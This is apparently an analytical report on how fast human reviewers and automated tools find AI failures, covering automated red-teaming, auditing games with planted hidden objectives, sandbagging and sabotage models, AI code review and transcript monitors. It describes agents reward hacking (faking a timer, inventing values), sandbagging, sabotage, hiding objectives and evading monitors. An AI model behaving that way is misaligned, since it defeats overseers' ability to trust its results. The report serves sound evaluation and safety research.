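The longer GPT-Red keeps finding new failures, the more failures that time can be spread over. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate in the competition's scenarios then fell below 4%. This is good for the model's safety, but the same attacker now finds far fewer failures per hour spent checking its results. OpenAI plans to train stronger attackers, which will take more work.

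A rate per human hour leaves out the cost of computing. Wallace and colleagues used roughly as much computing to train GPT-Red as OpenAI used for the later stages of training its recent GPT-5 models. Repeating that training could make the cost per defect very high. A smaller team could avoid most of the expense by using an existing model, since GPT-5.5 outperformed the typical human attack once it could test its attempts on the target.

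### A study that reports a discovery rate

One study, *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2025), does define its discovery rate as the number of unique, validated vulnerabilities per unit of time. It also compares the researchers' program with people, using GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model that anyone can download, as the target. Each method had the same number of queries.

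| Method | Validated vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Random prompts | 5 |
| Three human experts | 12 |
| Stored templates from public benchmarks | 18 |
| AdvPrompter, an earlier automated attacker | 23 |
| The new program | 47 |

The new program starts with example prompts, has a language model write variations, and keeps the ones that expose new or more serious problems. It also has to cover six categories of failure, which prevents it from submitting hundreds of versions of one attack. The experts found no vulnerabilities in one of the six categories, while the program found at least five in each.

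Wei and colleagues claim a discovery rate 3.9 times that of the experts. But 3.9 is also the ratio of the two counts, 47 and 12, for the same number of queries. It would equal the ratio of hourly rates only if both sides had worked for the same number of hours, and the researchers do not say how long the experts worked. The program can process about 120 prompts a minute, so it would reach its limit of 1,000 prompts in less than nine minutes, while three people would need far longer to write and assess that many.

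Comparing results at equal numbers of queries therefore favours the experts by ignoring the program's speed, but also favours the program by ignoring the time people spent building it. Wei and colleagues estimate that the program saves 3.9 hours of human work per vulnerability, at a cost of about $12.50 each for computing and access to models, though they do not explain how they calculated the hours. For 47 vulnerabilities, that is about 183 hours. The estimate probably leaves out the building time. If so, the program saves work on its first model only if it took less than 183 hours to build. It could save much more on later models if it kept finding new vulnerabilities.

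The result rests mainly on one model and three experts, and the researchers were testing their own program. Still, this is the closest of these comparisons to a fair count, because experts validated the vulnerabilities, the count excludes duplicates, and every method was used on the same target. It would also have compared detection rates if it had included the hours spent by the experts and by the program's developers.

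### Fixed suites and adaptive programs

The term "automated testing" often covers both stored test suites and adaptive programs like GPT-Red. A stored suite sends the same inputs to every version of a model, while an adaptive program uses each answer to choose its next input. If an attack nearly works, the program can change it and try again, as a human red-teamer would.

Stored attacks can find far fewer failures than new ones, even in the same scenarios. When OpenAI ran the competitors' stored attacks against GPT-5.6, none of them worked, though the automated grader wrongly marked one as a success. GPT-Red still succeeded in those scenarios, at a rate below 4%. A team with only the stored attacks would have concluded that no failures remained. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that people collectively succeeded on all of 29 shared scenarios and an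 automated search succeeded on 69%, while stored attacks did far worse.

People collectively count as successful if at least one competitor in a large field succeeds, and a company with three testers can't expect to match that. In the comparison with GPT-Red, the human figure seems to be an average over individual attacks, including those of weak competitors. This difference helps explain how people can look much better than a program in one study and much worse in another. For a team deciding how to spend 60 hours, the relevant human result would be what a few capable people find in the time available, which is somewhere between the two.

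If people find failures that a fixed suite misses, one likely reason is that they can respond to what the model does. An adaptive program such as GPT-Red can also do this, and it can try many more variations. People therefore need to contribute something else, such as a new kind of attack, a scenario nobody had thought to test, or better judgement about which failures matter. A study in which people beat a fixed suite is weak evidence that they would beat GPT-Red. GPT-Red's success is likewise weak evidence that a fixed suite could replace human testers.

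Fixed test suites and adaptive attack programs also require human work at different times. Most of the work on a fixed suite comes before its first run. With an adaptive program, people have to build or set up the attacker, choose its goals and limits, and then check new findings from every run. In OpenAI's test on an AI agent that runs an office vending machine, for example, people prepared GPT-Red by giving it three goals, a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then achieved all three goals against the real machine.

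Results from a fixed suite are still easier to compare than results from people or adaptive programs. If a new model fails 20 stored tests and the old one failed 40, the new model is better on those tests. If the number of failures an adaptive attacker finds drops from 40 to 20, the model may have improved, or the attacker may have had a worse run.

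## Searching a model for a planted flaw

The programs in the Maryland and NASA experiment had 34 known faults, so Basili and Selby could calculate what share each method found. Nobody knows how many flaws a real AI model has. Researchers get around this with auditing games, in which they train a flaw into a model and ask investigators who don't know what it is to find it. People have mostly done better in these games than programs working alone, but the hours they needed vary enormously between games.

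### A model with a hidden objective

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a language model the hidden aim of getting high scores from reward models. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, in place of human judges. It may have biases, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and a language model can learn to exploit them by adding chocolate whether or not users want it.

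The researchers planted the aim in three stages. They first trained the model on artificial documents describing 52 such biases. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases in its answers. The finished model also exploited the few they had left out, so it had apparently learned to score well with reward models in general and not just a list of habits. Finally, they trained it not to reveal the aim when questioned. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) later followed the same stages with a different model.

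Four teams investigated the original model, and three found the hidden objective. Those three had the model's internal numbers and its training data, which gave them something like code to read. The fourth could only test the model by sending it messages. One team's failure is weak evidence that reading works better than testing, and the training data made reading unusually rewarding. Marks (2025) admits in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that some of the documents more or less state what is wrong with the model, so anyone who finds one understands most of the answer at once.

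The researchers could sometimes expose the objective using messages alone. When they had the original model continue a third-person description of an AI assistant, 11.4% of its continuations revealed something about the biases. The same method almost never worked on the replica. The two models had nearly the same flaw, so how well a method works can depend heavily on how the flaw was planted.

### Automated investigators on the same model

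Anthropic later gave the same challenge to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use tools for studying its internal workings. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. The agent tended to stick with an early hypothesis. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

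That gain is large, but smaller than it could have been. If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, four runs would be enough for a 43% chance that at least one succeeded, and ten would give 75%. Runs of the same agent probably make similar mistakes, and the agent that combines their findings also has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Someone checking the single runs by hand would read almost seven wrong answers for every right one.

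Three of the four human teams succeeded, a rate of 75%, well above the agents' 42%. With only four teams, however, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%, so the result does not establish that people are better. The comparison also favours the agents in one respect, because Anthropic used the same game to develop and test them. People cannot practise this way, since they can't play again once they know the answer.

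Anthropic built another agent that looks for problems of any kind by holding hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced. A reader commented on the post that the missed behaviours included deliberately poor research work and code written only to pass particular tests, and that these were among the most dangerous of the ten. Both appear only in certain kinds of work, which may be why a broad search missed them.

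### From 240 hours to two

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a game with strict time limits, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). One team prepared models that deliberately did badly on some tests, which is known as sandbagging. A second team of three or four people had to tell these apart from harmless models, some of which had odd habits intended to mislead the investigators. The teams played a trial game with five simple models, then a two-phase final game with five harder ones.

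| Phase | Person-hours | Sandbagging models caught | Harmless models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | 40 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 3 |
| Final, first phase | 160 | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 |
| Final, second phase | 80 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 |

After 240 hours on the final game, the investigators had classified two of the five models correctly, which is slightly worse than tossing a coin. They had one valid finding, or about 0.004 per hour, and counting the time they spent preparing their methods would lower that rate further.

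One of the harmless models was a copy of a small model the investigators already trusted, padded to look larger. They expected better performance from a larger model, so they mistook its errors for sandbagging. Any method that depends on judging outputs has this problem, because a mistake is suspicious only if the model could have done better.

The investigators spent much of the first phase analysing transcripts, partly with automated tools, and trying different prompts. In the second phase, they could also train the models. After training on a single correct answer, one sandbagging model improved so much that they confidently identified it. They had correctly flagged the other sandbagging model in the first phase, but they became less suspicious of it in the second and ran out of time to try the same training on the tasks where it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues later found that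 this training would probably have exposed it. The low rate is therefore partly due to how the team divided its hours.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game at Anthropic with five models. Three were trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were harmless. An automated auditor first produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 scenarios. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to examine the results, and he classified all five models correctly. Finding three saboteurs in two hours is a rate of 1.5 valid findings per hour, 360 times the rate in the sandbagging game.

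Most of that difference probably comes from the planted flaws. Anthropic's researchers had not trained the saboteur models to hide their sabotage, and some of the models wrote openly about their goal. The other team had designed its models to fool investigators. The detection rate in an auditing game depends at least as much on the flaw as on the method, so comparing rates from different games tells us very little about whether people or programs are faster.

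The Anthropic game gives some evidence about how to divide the work. The automated auditor's summary and average scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The auditor had almost always identified the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but it lost this evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. The researcher found the other two saboteurs by reading some of the highest-scoring transcripts himself. Reading all 2,100 at three minutes each would have taken 105 hours, so the auditor's scores saved him a great deal of time even though its conclusions were poor.

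The summary failed partly because the harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. Treutlein and colleagues note that all three saboteurs would have stood out from a released model by their scores alone.

### AuditBench and Petri

A game with one model cannot show how much the result depends on which flaw was planted. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted each of 14 behaviours in four versions of a model, making 56 models. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An investigating agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have overtaken, made 16 attempts on each model with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt and succeeded if any of them was right.

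With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. It had a second model write many varied openings for the target to continue, then gave the agent the results. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it often didn't, and its success rate hardly changed. Human testers in the earlier experiments also found much more when something suggested what to try.

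Ten guesses per attempt are a lot for a person to check. At a success rate of 35.5%, the agent makes about 28 guesses for each attempt that finds the flaw. If a person spent ten minutes on each guess, checking them all would take 4.7 hours per finding, or 2.9 hours with the best tool. AuditBench had no human investigators, so it doesn't show whether they would need more or less time to find the flaw themselves.

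A tool can also make the agent worse. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent summaries from Petri, an automated auditor that Anthropic released in October 2025, the agent's success rate fell to 30.9%. Its successes in finding one behaviour, giving in to users who are wrong, rose from 17 to 41 of 64 attempts. For another, an excessive concern for animal welfare, they fell from 60 to 37. The summaries led the agent to pursue what Petri had flagged and to ask fewer questions of its own.

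Petri works from written scenarios. One model plays the users and the surroundings, and another scores the conversations so that people can read the most worrying ones. According to Anthropic, a researcher can test an idea about a model's behaviour this way with only minutes of hands-on work. The company has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Inspect Petri*, the guide to a version of the software, Meridian Labs estimates that a full run typically takes a few hours and incurs a noticeable bill for access to the models.

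Those minutes do not include the time spent devising scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70, for a total of 181, and explains that most of the time goes into listing behaviours that might be worth testing. As with any test suite, people can reuse the scenarios on later models. The published Petri results give average scores for each kind of misbehaviour, but no count of distinct failures or log of human hours, so they cannot be used to calculate failures found per hour.

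The new version is also meant to handle models that notice they are being tested and behave better as a result. More realistic scenarios and a filter on the auditor's behaviour reduced open signs that Claude models had noticed the test by a median of 47%. But some models then overlooked the opportunity to misbehave because the scenarios were more realistic, so the test no longer measured what it was meant to. Testers of ordinary code rarely have this problem, because a program with a seeded fault usually behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it.

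### Planted flaws and seeded faults

Planting a flaw in a model, like seeding a fault in code, lets researchers measure what an investigator missed. Marks points out that without a known flaw, they can check only whether the reported problems are real.

Each program in the Maryland and NASA experiment had between six and twelve faults, so a single session produced a count. A model in an auditing game usually has one planted flaw, and a session ends in success or failure, so measuring a rate with any precision takes many models or many teams. Models also take a lot of work to prepare. One of the researchers behind the hidden-objective model later estimated that it had taken eight to twelve months of full-time work, though a similar one would now take much less.

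Seeding a fault in a program usually means changing only a line or two. Training a flaw into a model can change its behaviour in other ways, and the original model already has flaws. An AuditBench agent gets no credit for reporting one of those original flaws, even though it is a real problem.

Investigators also know that there is something to find. The AuditBench agent's task is to identify a planted behaviour, so it never has to decide that a model is fine. That decision takes up much of the work in an ordinary audit, and investigators can get it badly wrong. In the first phase of the sandbagging game, investigators flagged all three harmless models.

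It is less clear whether planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones. Narrow training leaves traces inside a model that some tools can detect, which makes planted flaws easier to find. But researchers often also train the model to deny the flaw, which is not the case for most natural flaws. AuditBench gives an idea of how much the training matters. The same 14 behaviours were planted in all four versions, but the agent's success rate, averaged over all the tools, ranged from 51.3% of attempts on the easiest version to 22.2% on the hardest.

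This uncertainty affects a common use of seeded faults, which is to estimate how many natural ones remain:

natural flaws in total = natural flaws found / share of planted flaws found

If investigators find ten natural flaws in a model and 51.3% of the planted ones, the formula gives about 19 natural flaws in total, so about nine remain to be found. If they find only 22.2% of the planted ones, it gives about 45, so about 35 remain. The training method alone can change the estimate of what remains by a factor of almost four. The formula assumes that natural and planted flaws are equally hard to find.

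Marks worries that researchers could develop methods that work only on planted flaws. He suggests also testing investigators on released models whose problems users have already discovered, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew because it flattered people too much. Basili and Selby similarly used faults that the original programmers had made by accident. Such tests would cover only the flaws that somebody had noticed, and an investigator who follows the news might already know the answer.

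## AI-written code: automated tests against maintainers' review

When an AI model writes code, people and automated tests can judge the same output. Nobody has to plant flaws, and neither method can gain an advantage from better prompts, so any difference comes from how well each judges the code. Reviewers can also inspect the code as they would any other program, which is unusual for model output. A wrong line is both a fault in the program and a failure of the model.

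The main comparisons use open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the program. Maintainers reject many changes that pass the tests, though the tests also reject some correct changes. Researchers have published very little about how long the reviews take.

### Fifteen changes, none ready to merge

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, took 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Experienced developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the tasks without seeing the developers' tests. It passed all the tests for a task 38% of the time.

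METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the agent's changes, one per task. Four had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was fit to merge as it stood. The table converts METR's percentages into numbers of changes.

| Problem found by reviewers | Among 11 changes that failed the tests | Among 4 changes that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Main function missing or wrong | 11 | 1 |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 10 | 4 |
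| Documentation missing or poor | 8 (of 9 that needed it) | 3 |
| Formatting, style or type errors | 8 | 3 |
| Other poor code quality | 7 | 2 |

The tests caught 11 of the 12 changes whose main function was wrong. They were almost no help in finding the other problems, which were about as common in changes that passed as in changes that failed. In one task, the agent had to write a function that cuts up text without splitting emoji. Its version worked, but it was longer than the developer's, repeated some checks and didn't use a helper function that the project already had.

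METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of these changes mergeable, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. That implies about 48 minutes for those that had failed. Someone other than the original developers made these rough estimates of repair time. METR did not report how long the reviews took.

The sample is also very small. None of the four changes that passed the tests were mergeable, but the true share could still be as high as 60%. Both projects have strict standards for documentation and style, and the model is now old.

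### What maintainers would merge

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a larger study that used real maintainers. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, and most of the changes had passed the tests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem has tests that fail on the original code and should pass once the problem is fixed, and regression tests for everything else.

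METR did not tell the maintainers who had written each change, and mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of those. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose changes the maintainers would have merged 34% of the time would score 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Models scored about 24 percentage points higher on the tests than in the maintainers' reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only half of those that take about eight minutes when judged by the maintainers.

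Some rejected changes did not fix the problem or broke something else, while others worked but were badly written. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the problems, and all five models date from 2024 or 2025, so the result is weak evidence of how good current models are and better evidence of what tests miss.

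The 68% is also a reason for caution about human review. If every merged human change was acceptable, the maintainers wrongly rejected about one in three. That estimate is probably too high, because a project's standards can rise over the years, and the maintainers rated the human changes as 90% of the way to mergeable on average. Still, maintainers' decisions depend partly on taste. The maintainers recorded their review times, but METR did not publish them, so the study gives no figure for failures found per hour.

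Passing tests can be especially misleading for security fixes. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) examined repairs by ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to six serious vulnerabilities. The models often blocked only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added a check that made the tests pass but left the underlying fault in place. Six difficult cases cannot establish a general failure rate, but they show why a person who understands the vulnerability may reject a fix that passes every test.

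### Tests that reject correct code

Tests also raise false alarms. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 82 problems (59.4%).

In 49 of these, the tests were too narrow because they required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a model that solved the problem with a differently named function would fail. In another 26, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description did not include. One description covered a single mathematical error, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.

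The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, though people often quote it as if it covered the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model kept failing, so one would expect to find bad tests among them. The 82 problems with bad tests are 16% of the full 500, and that is a minimum because OpenAI did not audit the rest. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a research group's page about the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10% and now labels it "Flawed".

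METR found far fewer false alarms. Its maintainers reviewed changes that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. The sample was small and not random. The models METR studied were also mostly weaker than the ones OpenAI was concerned with, and a bad test can't wrongly reject a solution that is wrong anyway.

Tests that reject correct solutions matter more as models improve. Suppose the tests for 82 of 500 problems reject every solution, and the other tests are perfect. If a model solves half the problems correctly, the tests report 291 failures, of which 41 (14%) are false alarms. If it solves 95% correctly, they report 103 failures, of which 78 (76%) are false alarms, so someone has to check about four reported failures to find one real one.

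A model can also pass the tests because it has memorized the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from their descriptions alone. In one, the tests required a setting called "edit_only", and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the name from the project's release notes. Models can therefore fail fewer of the benchmark's problems over time without getting better at programming.

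OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every published ranking should come with a record of audits, hidden requirements and checks for leaked answers, plus a second score on any cleaner subset. That would help readers, but the audits take a lot of human time. Six reviews of each of 138 problems come to 828 reviews. If each review took half an hour, finding the 82 flawed problems took about five hours per flawed problem.

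### FrontierCode and the automated maintainer

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, is meant to capture a maintainer's judgement in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects and listed what a good solution must do. Some requirements are blockers, without which a maintainer would refuse the change. A solution that misses a blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is a weighted total of the requirements it meets.

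Ordinary tests check behaviour. Other programs check that the change stays within certain files or under a size limit, and language models judge whether the code is readable and follows the project's conventions. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the unfixed code. They should fail, since a test that passes before the fix cannot detect the problem.

To keep tests from being too narrow, a language model can change the names in them to match the agent's solution. A correct solution to the "get_annotation" problem could then pass regardless of the function's name.

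One task shows what the extra requirements add. The agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning but sent the remaining lines straight to the error output. The user sees the same message either way, but if somebody later changes where the new function sends warnings, the message will split in two. The maintainer had made this a blocker, but a test of the program's current output would not detect it.

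Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) has larger tasks and 43% more blockers. Some blockers check whether the agent did things the instructions only imply, such as fixing the same bug in a second place. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% at launch, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Kimi K3 17.7%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) then reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. The share of solutions that pass every blocker is at least as high as these scores, because even a mergeable solution can lose marks on smaller points.

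Lu and colleagues report that their grader has an 81% lower rate of false positives (bad solutions that pass) than SWE-Bench Pro, a successor to SWE-bench Verified. They tried to cheat each task with deliberately lazy solutions, and also wrote unusual but valid ones to see whether the grader would reject them. They do not say how often a maintainer who had not helped write the requirements would agree with the grader. METR's result suggests that perfect agreement is impossible, since maintainers disagree with decisions their own projects have already made.

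This automation took maintainers more than 40 hours per task, enough time for 80 half-hour reviews. But Cognition originally ran each model five times at every reasoning setting, so eight models with two settings each would produce 80 solutions per task. Grading each further solution takes almost no human time, provided that nobody needs to check the grader's verdicts.

### AI code reviewers

Language models can also review code without a maintainer's list of requirements. In 2024, OpenAI tested CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to point out mistakes in ChatGPT's code. Some of the code it was trained on contained bugs that people had inserted deliberately. CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the code. For mistakes that ChatGPT had made itself, judges preferred CriticGPT's comments to human ones 63% of the time. CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist. People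 working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and raised fewer false alarms.

So in 2024, people already contributed most by filtering the model's findings. But filtering may not save time. In the experiment by Tufano and colleagues, people who started from GPT-4's comments took as long as people who reviewed the code by themselves.

More recently, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* used both AI agents and people to look for flaws in the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. Agents then investigated these by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision on each. Separately, five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinions before seeing the automated analysis.

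| | Agents and one researcher | Five engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Share of all 731 tasks | 27.4% | 34.1% |
| Share with tests that check too little, as the main flaw | 4.1% | 9.4% |

The engineers found more flaws than the agents did, especially tests that would let an incomplete solution through. To notice that kind of flaw, a reviewer has to think of what is missing, which may be harder than spotting a requirement that should not be there. The agents raised few obvious false alarms, since "not broken" was never the engineers' most common verdict on a flagged task.

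OpenAI did not publish hours, but the number of reviewers allows a rough comparison. If the researcher spent as long on each task as each engineer did, the engineers used five times as many hours to find 25% more broken tasks. The researcher with agents therefore found about four times as many per human hour. However, OpenAI used five engineers to make the verdicts more reliable. If one engineer could have found the same 249 tasks alone, that engineer would have found about 25% more per hour than the researcher with agents. The comparison also leaves out the time spent building the automated system, and neither group looked for flaws in the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

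Cognition says that an AI agent auditing FrontierCode's tasks found a security vulnerability in code that a project's maintainers had already accepted. A person confirmed the vulnerability, and Cognition reported it to the maintainers. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens, but it shows that an AI reviewer can find problems that human reviewers miss.

### More failures per change, fewer per hour

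Tests are good at catching code that breaks existing features or does the wrong thing in a situation somebody anticipated. Reviewers also notice code that works today but will be hard to maintain, fixes that miss the real cause, and missing tests or documentation. They can judge a solution that the author of the tests never imagined. But they may disagree with one another, and they have to review every new change from scratch.

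METR's 15 changes show how reviewers can find more failures than tests per change but fewer per hour. The reviewers recorded 57 problems, counting each kind once per change, while the tests flagged 11 changes, so review found about five times as much. For the hourly comparison, suppose that a review takes 30 minutes, checking a failed test takes five minutes, writing tests takes an hour per task, and each later model fails in the same way as the first.

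| What counts as a failure | Review, per hour | Existing tests, per hour | New tests on one model, per hour | Models needed for new tests to overtake review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the 57 problems | 7.6 | 12 | 0.7 | 29 |
| Only a missing or wrong main function | 1.6 | 12 | 0.7 | 3 |

When the tests already exist, as METR's did, testing finds failures faster by either count, even though it misses most of the problems. If somebody has to write the tests first, review is much faster for a single model. How many models it takes for testing to catch up depends mostly on whether poor documentation and style count as failures. A team that cares only about whether the code works would do better to write tests if it checks three or more models, but a maintainer who cares about all 57 problems might never check enough models to make writing tests worthwhile.

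Running existing tests first and reviewing only the changes that pass would avoid much of this choice. In METR's sample, that would leave four changes to review and cut review time from 7.5 hours to two. Reviewers would still catch the one change that passed even though its main function was wrong, along with 12 other problems. But nobody would review correct changes that bad tests had rejected, and for a very good model those could be most of the rejections.

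## Reading the transcripts of AI agents

Tests of AI-written code check the finished product. But AI agents also book flights, search the web and carry out research, and an agent can reach the right result in an unacceptable way. An automated score records only whether the agent finished the task, so somebody has to examine the transcript to find out how it did so.

A reviewer who reads the transcript might discover that the agent cheated, for instance by looking up the answers online, or that it did something unsafe, such as charging the wrong credit card. The reviewer might also find that something in the test environment broke, so the agent didn't have a fair chance, or that the agent succeeded with a lucky guess.

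### Problems that the scores had hidden

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, found all of these problems. They tested agents built on nine models on nine benchmarks, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. They then had GPT-5 screen 2,184 transcripts from four of the benchmarks, using Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce. For each benchmark, they wrote questions about problems such as violated instructions, failed tools and cheating, and GPT-5 flagged the transcripts that matched.

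In eight runs on a set of web research tasks, agents came across the benchmark's answers online. Some noticed this and carried on without using the answers, so a reviewer has to read on to see whether an agent cheated. One of the clearer cases came from a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce scientific results by running the original code. When the code produced errors, an agent built on DeepSeek V3 wrote made-up values into it.

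In an airline customer-service test, Claude Opus 4.1 charged $2,010 to the wrong payment method for a customer with a budget of $1,000. A score cannot reflect how bad such a mistake is. A typical web benchmark gives the same score of zero to an agent that declines to answer and one that leaks the user's card details.

On three benchmarks, agents met an obstacle, such as a crashed browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. The obstacle did not necessarily cause the failure. On one of the three, a set of scientific programming problems, agents also met obstacles in 28% of the runs that solved at least part of the task.

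The screening also exposed a mistake in the airline test. The test's official agent came with a file of worked examples, some of which were questions from the test. The scores alone would have shown only that the agents did well. Kapoor and colleagues had to throw away the results of these runs, on which they had already spent about $1,000.

People then checked 116 of GPT-5's flags and confirmed about 93% of them: 87% of the 49 on the web research tasks, 94% of the 36 on the airline test, and all 31 on the benchmark for reproducing scientific results. But those 31 flags marked agents that had checked their own work, which is a good habit, not a failure. The other 85 were for breaking instructions, such as by charging the wrong amount. Nobody reported a similar check of the flags for cheating or broken environments. Kapoor and colleagues also did not measure how many problems GPT-5 missed,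 because confirming a flag is much easier than showing that a long transcript contains no problems.

### How many transcripts a person can read in an hour

According to Transluce, a transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. A transcript of 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words, would take ten hours to read at 250 words a minute. Most transcripts are shorter, and reviewers skim them.

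Three studies from 2026 give reading times. In *Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues), three experienced data scientists checked errors that language models had flagged in 225 transcripts. In *Beyond Final Answers*, reviewers looked for false or unsupported steps in the work of agents on industrial tasks. In *Inter-Agent Influence*, 247 online workers answered set questions about 300 transcripts in which one agent might have deceived or pressured another.

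| Study | Material | Minutes per transcript | Transcripts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Final Answers* | Industrial tasks | 8–12 | 5–7.5 |
| *Inter-Agent Influence* | Dealings between agents | 10–40 | 1.5–6 |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Customer service | 20 | 3 |
| Pisupati and colleagues | Data analysis code | 30 | 2 |
| Earlier work cited by Pisupati and colleagues | Repairs to real software | about 120 | 0.5 |

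These rates are probably too high for a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for. The data scientists, for example, only had to confirm or reject errors that a model had already pointed out.

At three transcripts an hour, a team with 60 hours could read 180. Reading all 21,730 runs on the leaderboard would take about 7,200 hours. Even at the UK minimum wage of £12.71 an hour, which the online workers were guaranteed, that would cost about £92,000, far more than the runs cost. Checking 116 flags at the same pace would take about 39 hours.

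Models that screen transcripts are useful but make many mistakes. The best one that Pisupati and colleagues tried located errors correctly 88% of the time, but both located and explained them correctly only 65% of the time. In *Beyond Final Answers*, people agreed with the model's assessment in about 60 to 65% of cases. Human readers also miss failures. The testers in the Maryland and NASA experiment noticed only 70.3% of the failures visible to them, and the programs they tested produced much less output than an agent does.

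A team can find more problems per hour by choosing carefully which transcripts to read. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) is a guide by researchers from METR, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other organisations. It suggests looking at, among other things, runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, runs that hit a limit, and cases where a model solved a hard task but failed an easier one.

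### What an automated monitor misses

To measure how well models screen transcripts, METR (2025) collected 10,919 transcripts from agents working on software and research tasks, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. Many of the bad examples came from models that METR had told to sabotage their work, so they resemble planted flaws. But 103 were natural cases of reward hacking, in which an agent tries to get a good score by ignoring or evading the rules of the task.

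METR estimated that during an evaluation its staff could cope with a monitor that wrongly flagged 5% of harmless transcripts. At that setting, the best monitor caught 87% of the reward hacking. Suppose an evaluation produces 10,000 transcripts and 1% contain reward hacking. The monitor would flag 87 real cases and 495 harmless transcripts. At three an hour, people would need 194 hours to check them all and would find one real case every 2.2 hours. If they read transcripts at random, they would need 33 hours per case. The monitor therefore makes them about 15 times faster, assuming that they recognise every case they read. (These are cases, not distinct failures.)

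The 13 missed cases could include obvious ones. In one run, METR asked an agent to make a program faster, and the agent changed the clock so that the program seemed to run 1,000 times faster than it did. A monitor built on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave the transcript a cheating score of zero. METR found several other obvious cases that its monitors had missed, though newer models may well do better.

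Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is harder to find because a transcript may contain no sign of it. The best monitor caught 78% of METR's examples, and monitors did worse when METR hid the agents' written reasoning. METR warns that skilful sandbagging could look exactly like a weaker model's work, and the investigators in the sandbagging game confused the two.

### Four break-ins found in old records

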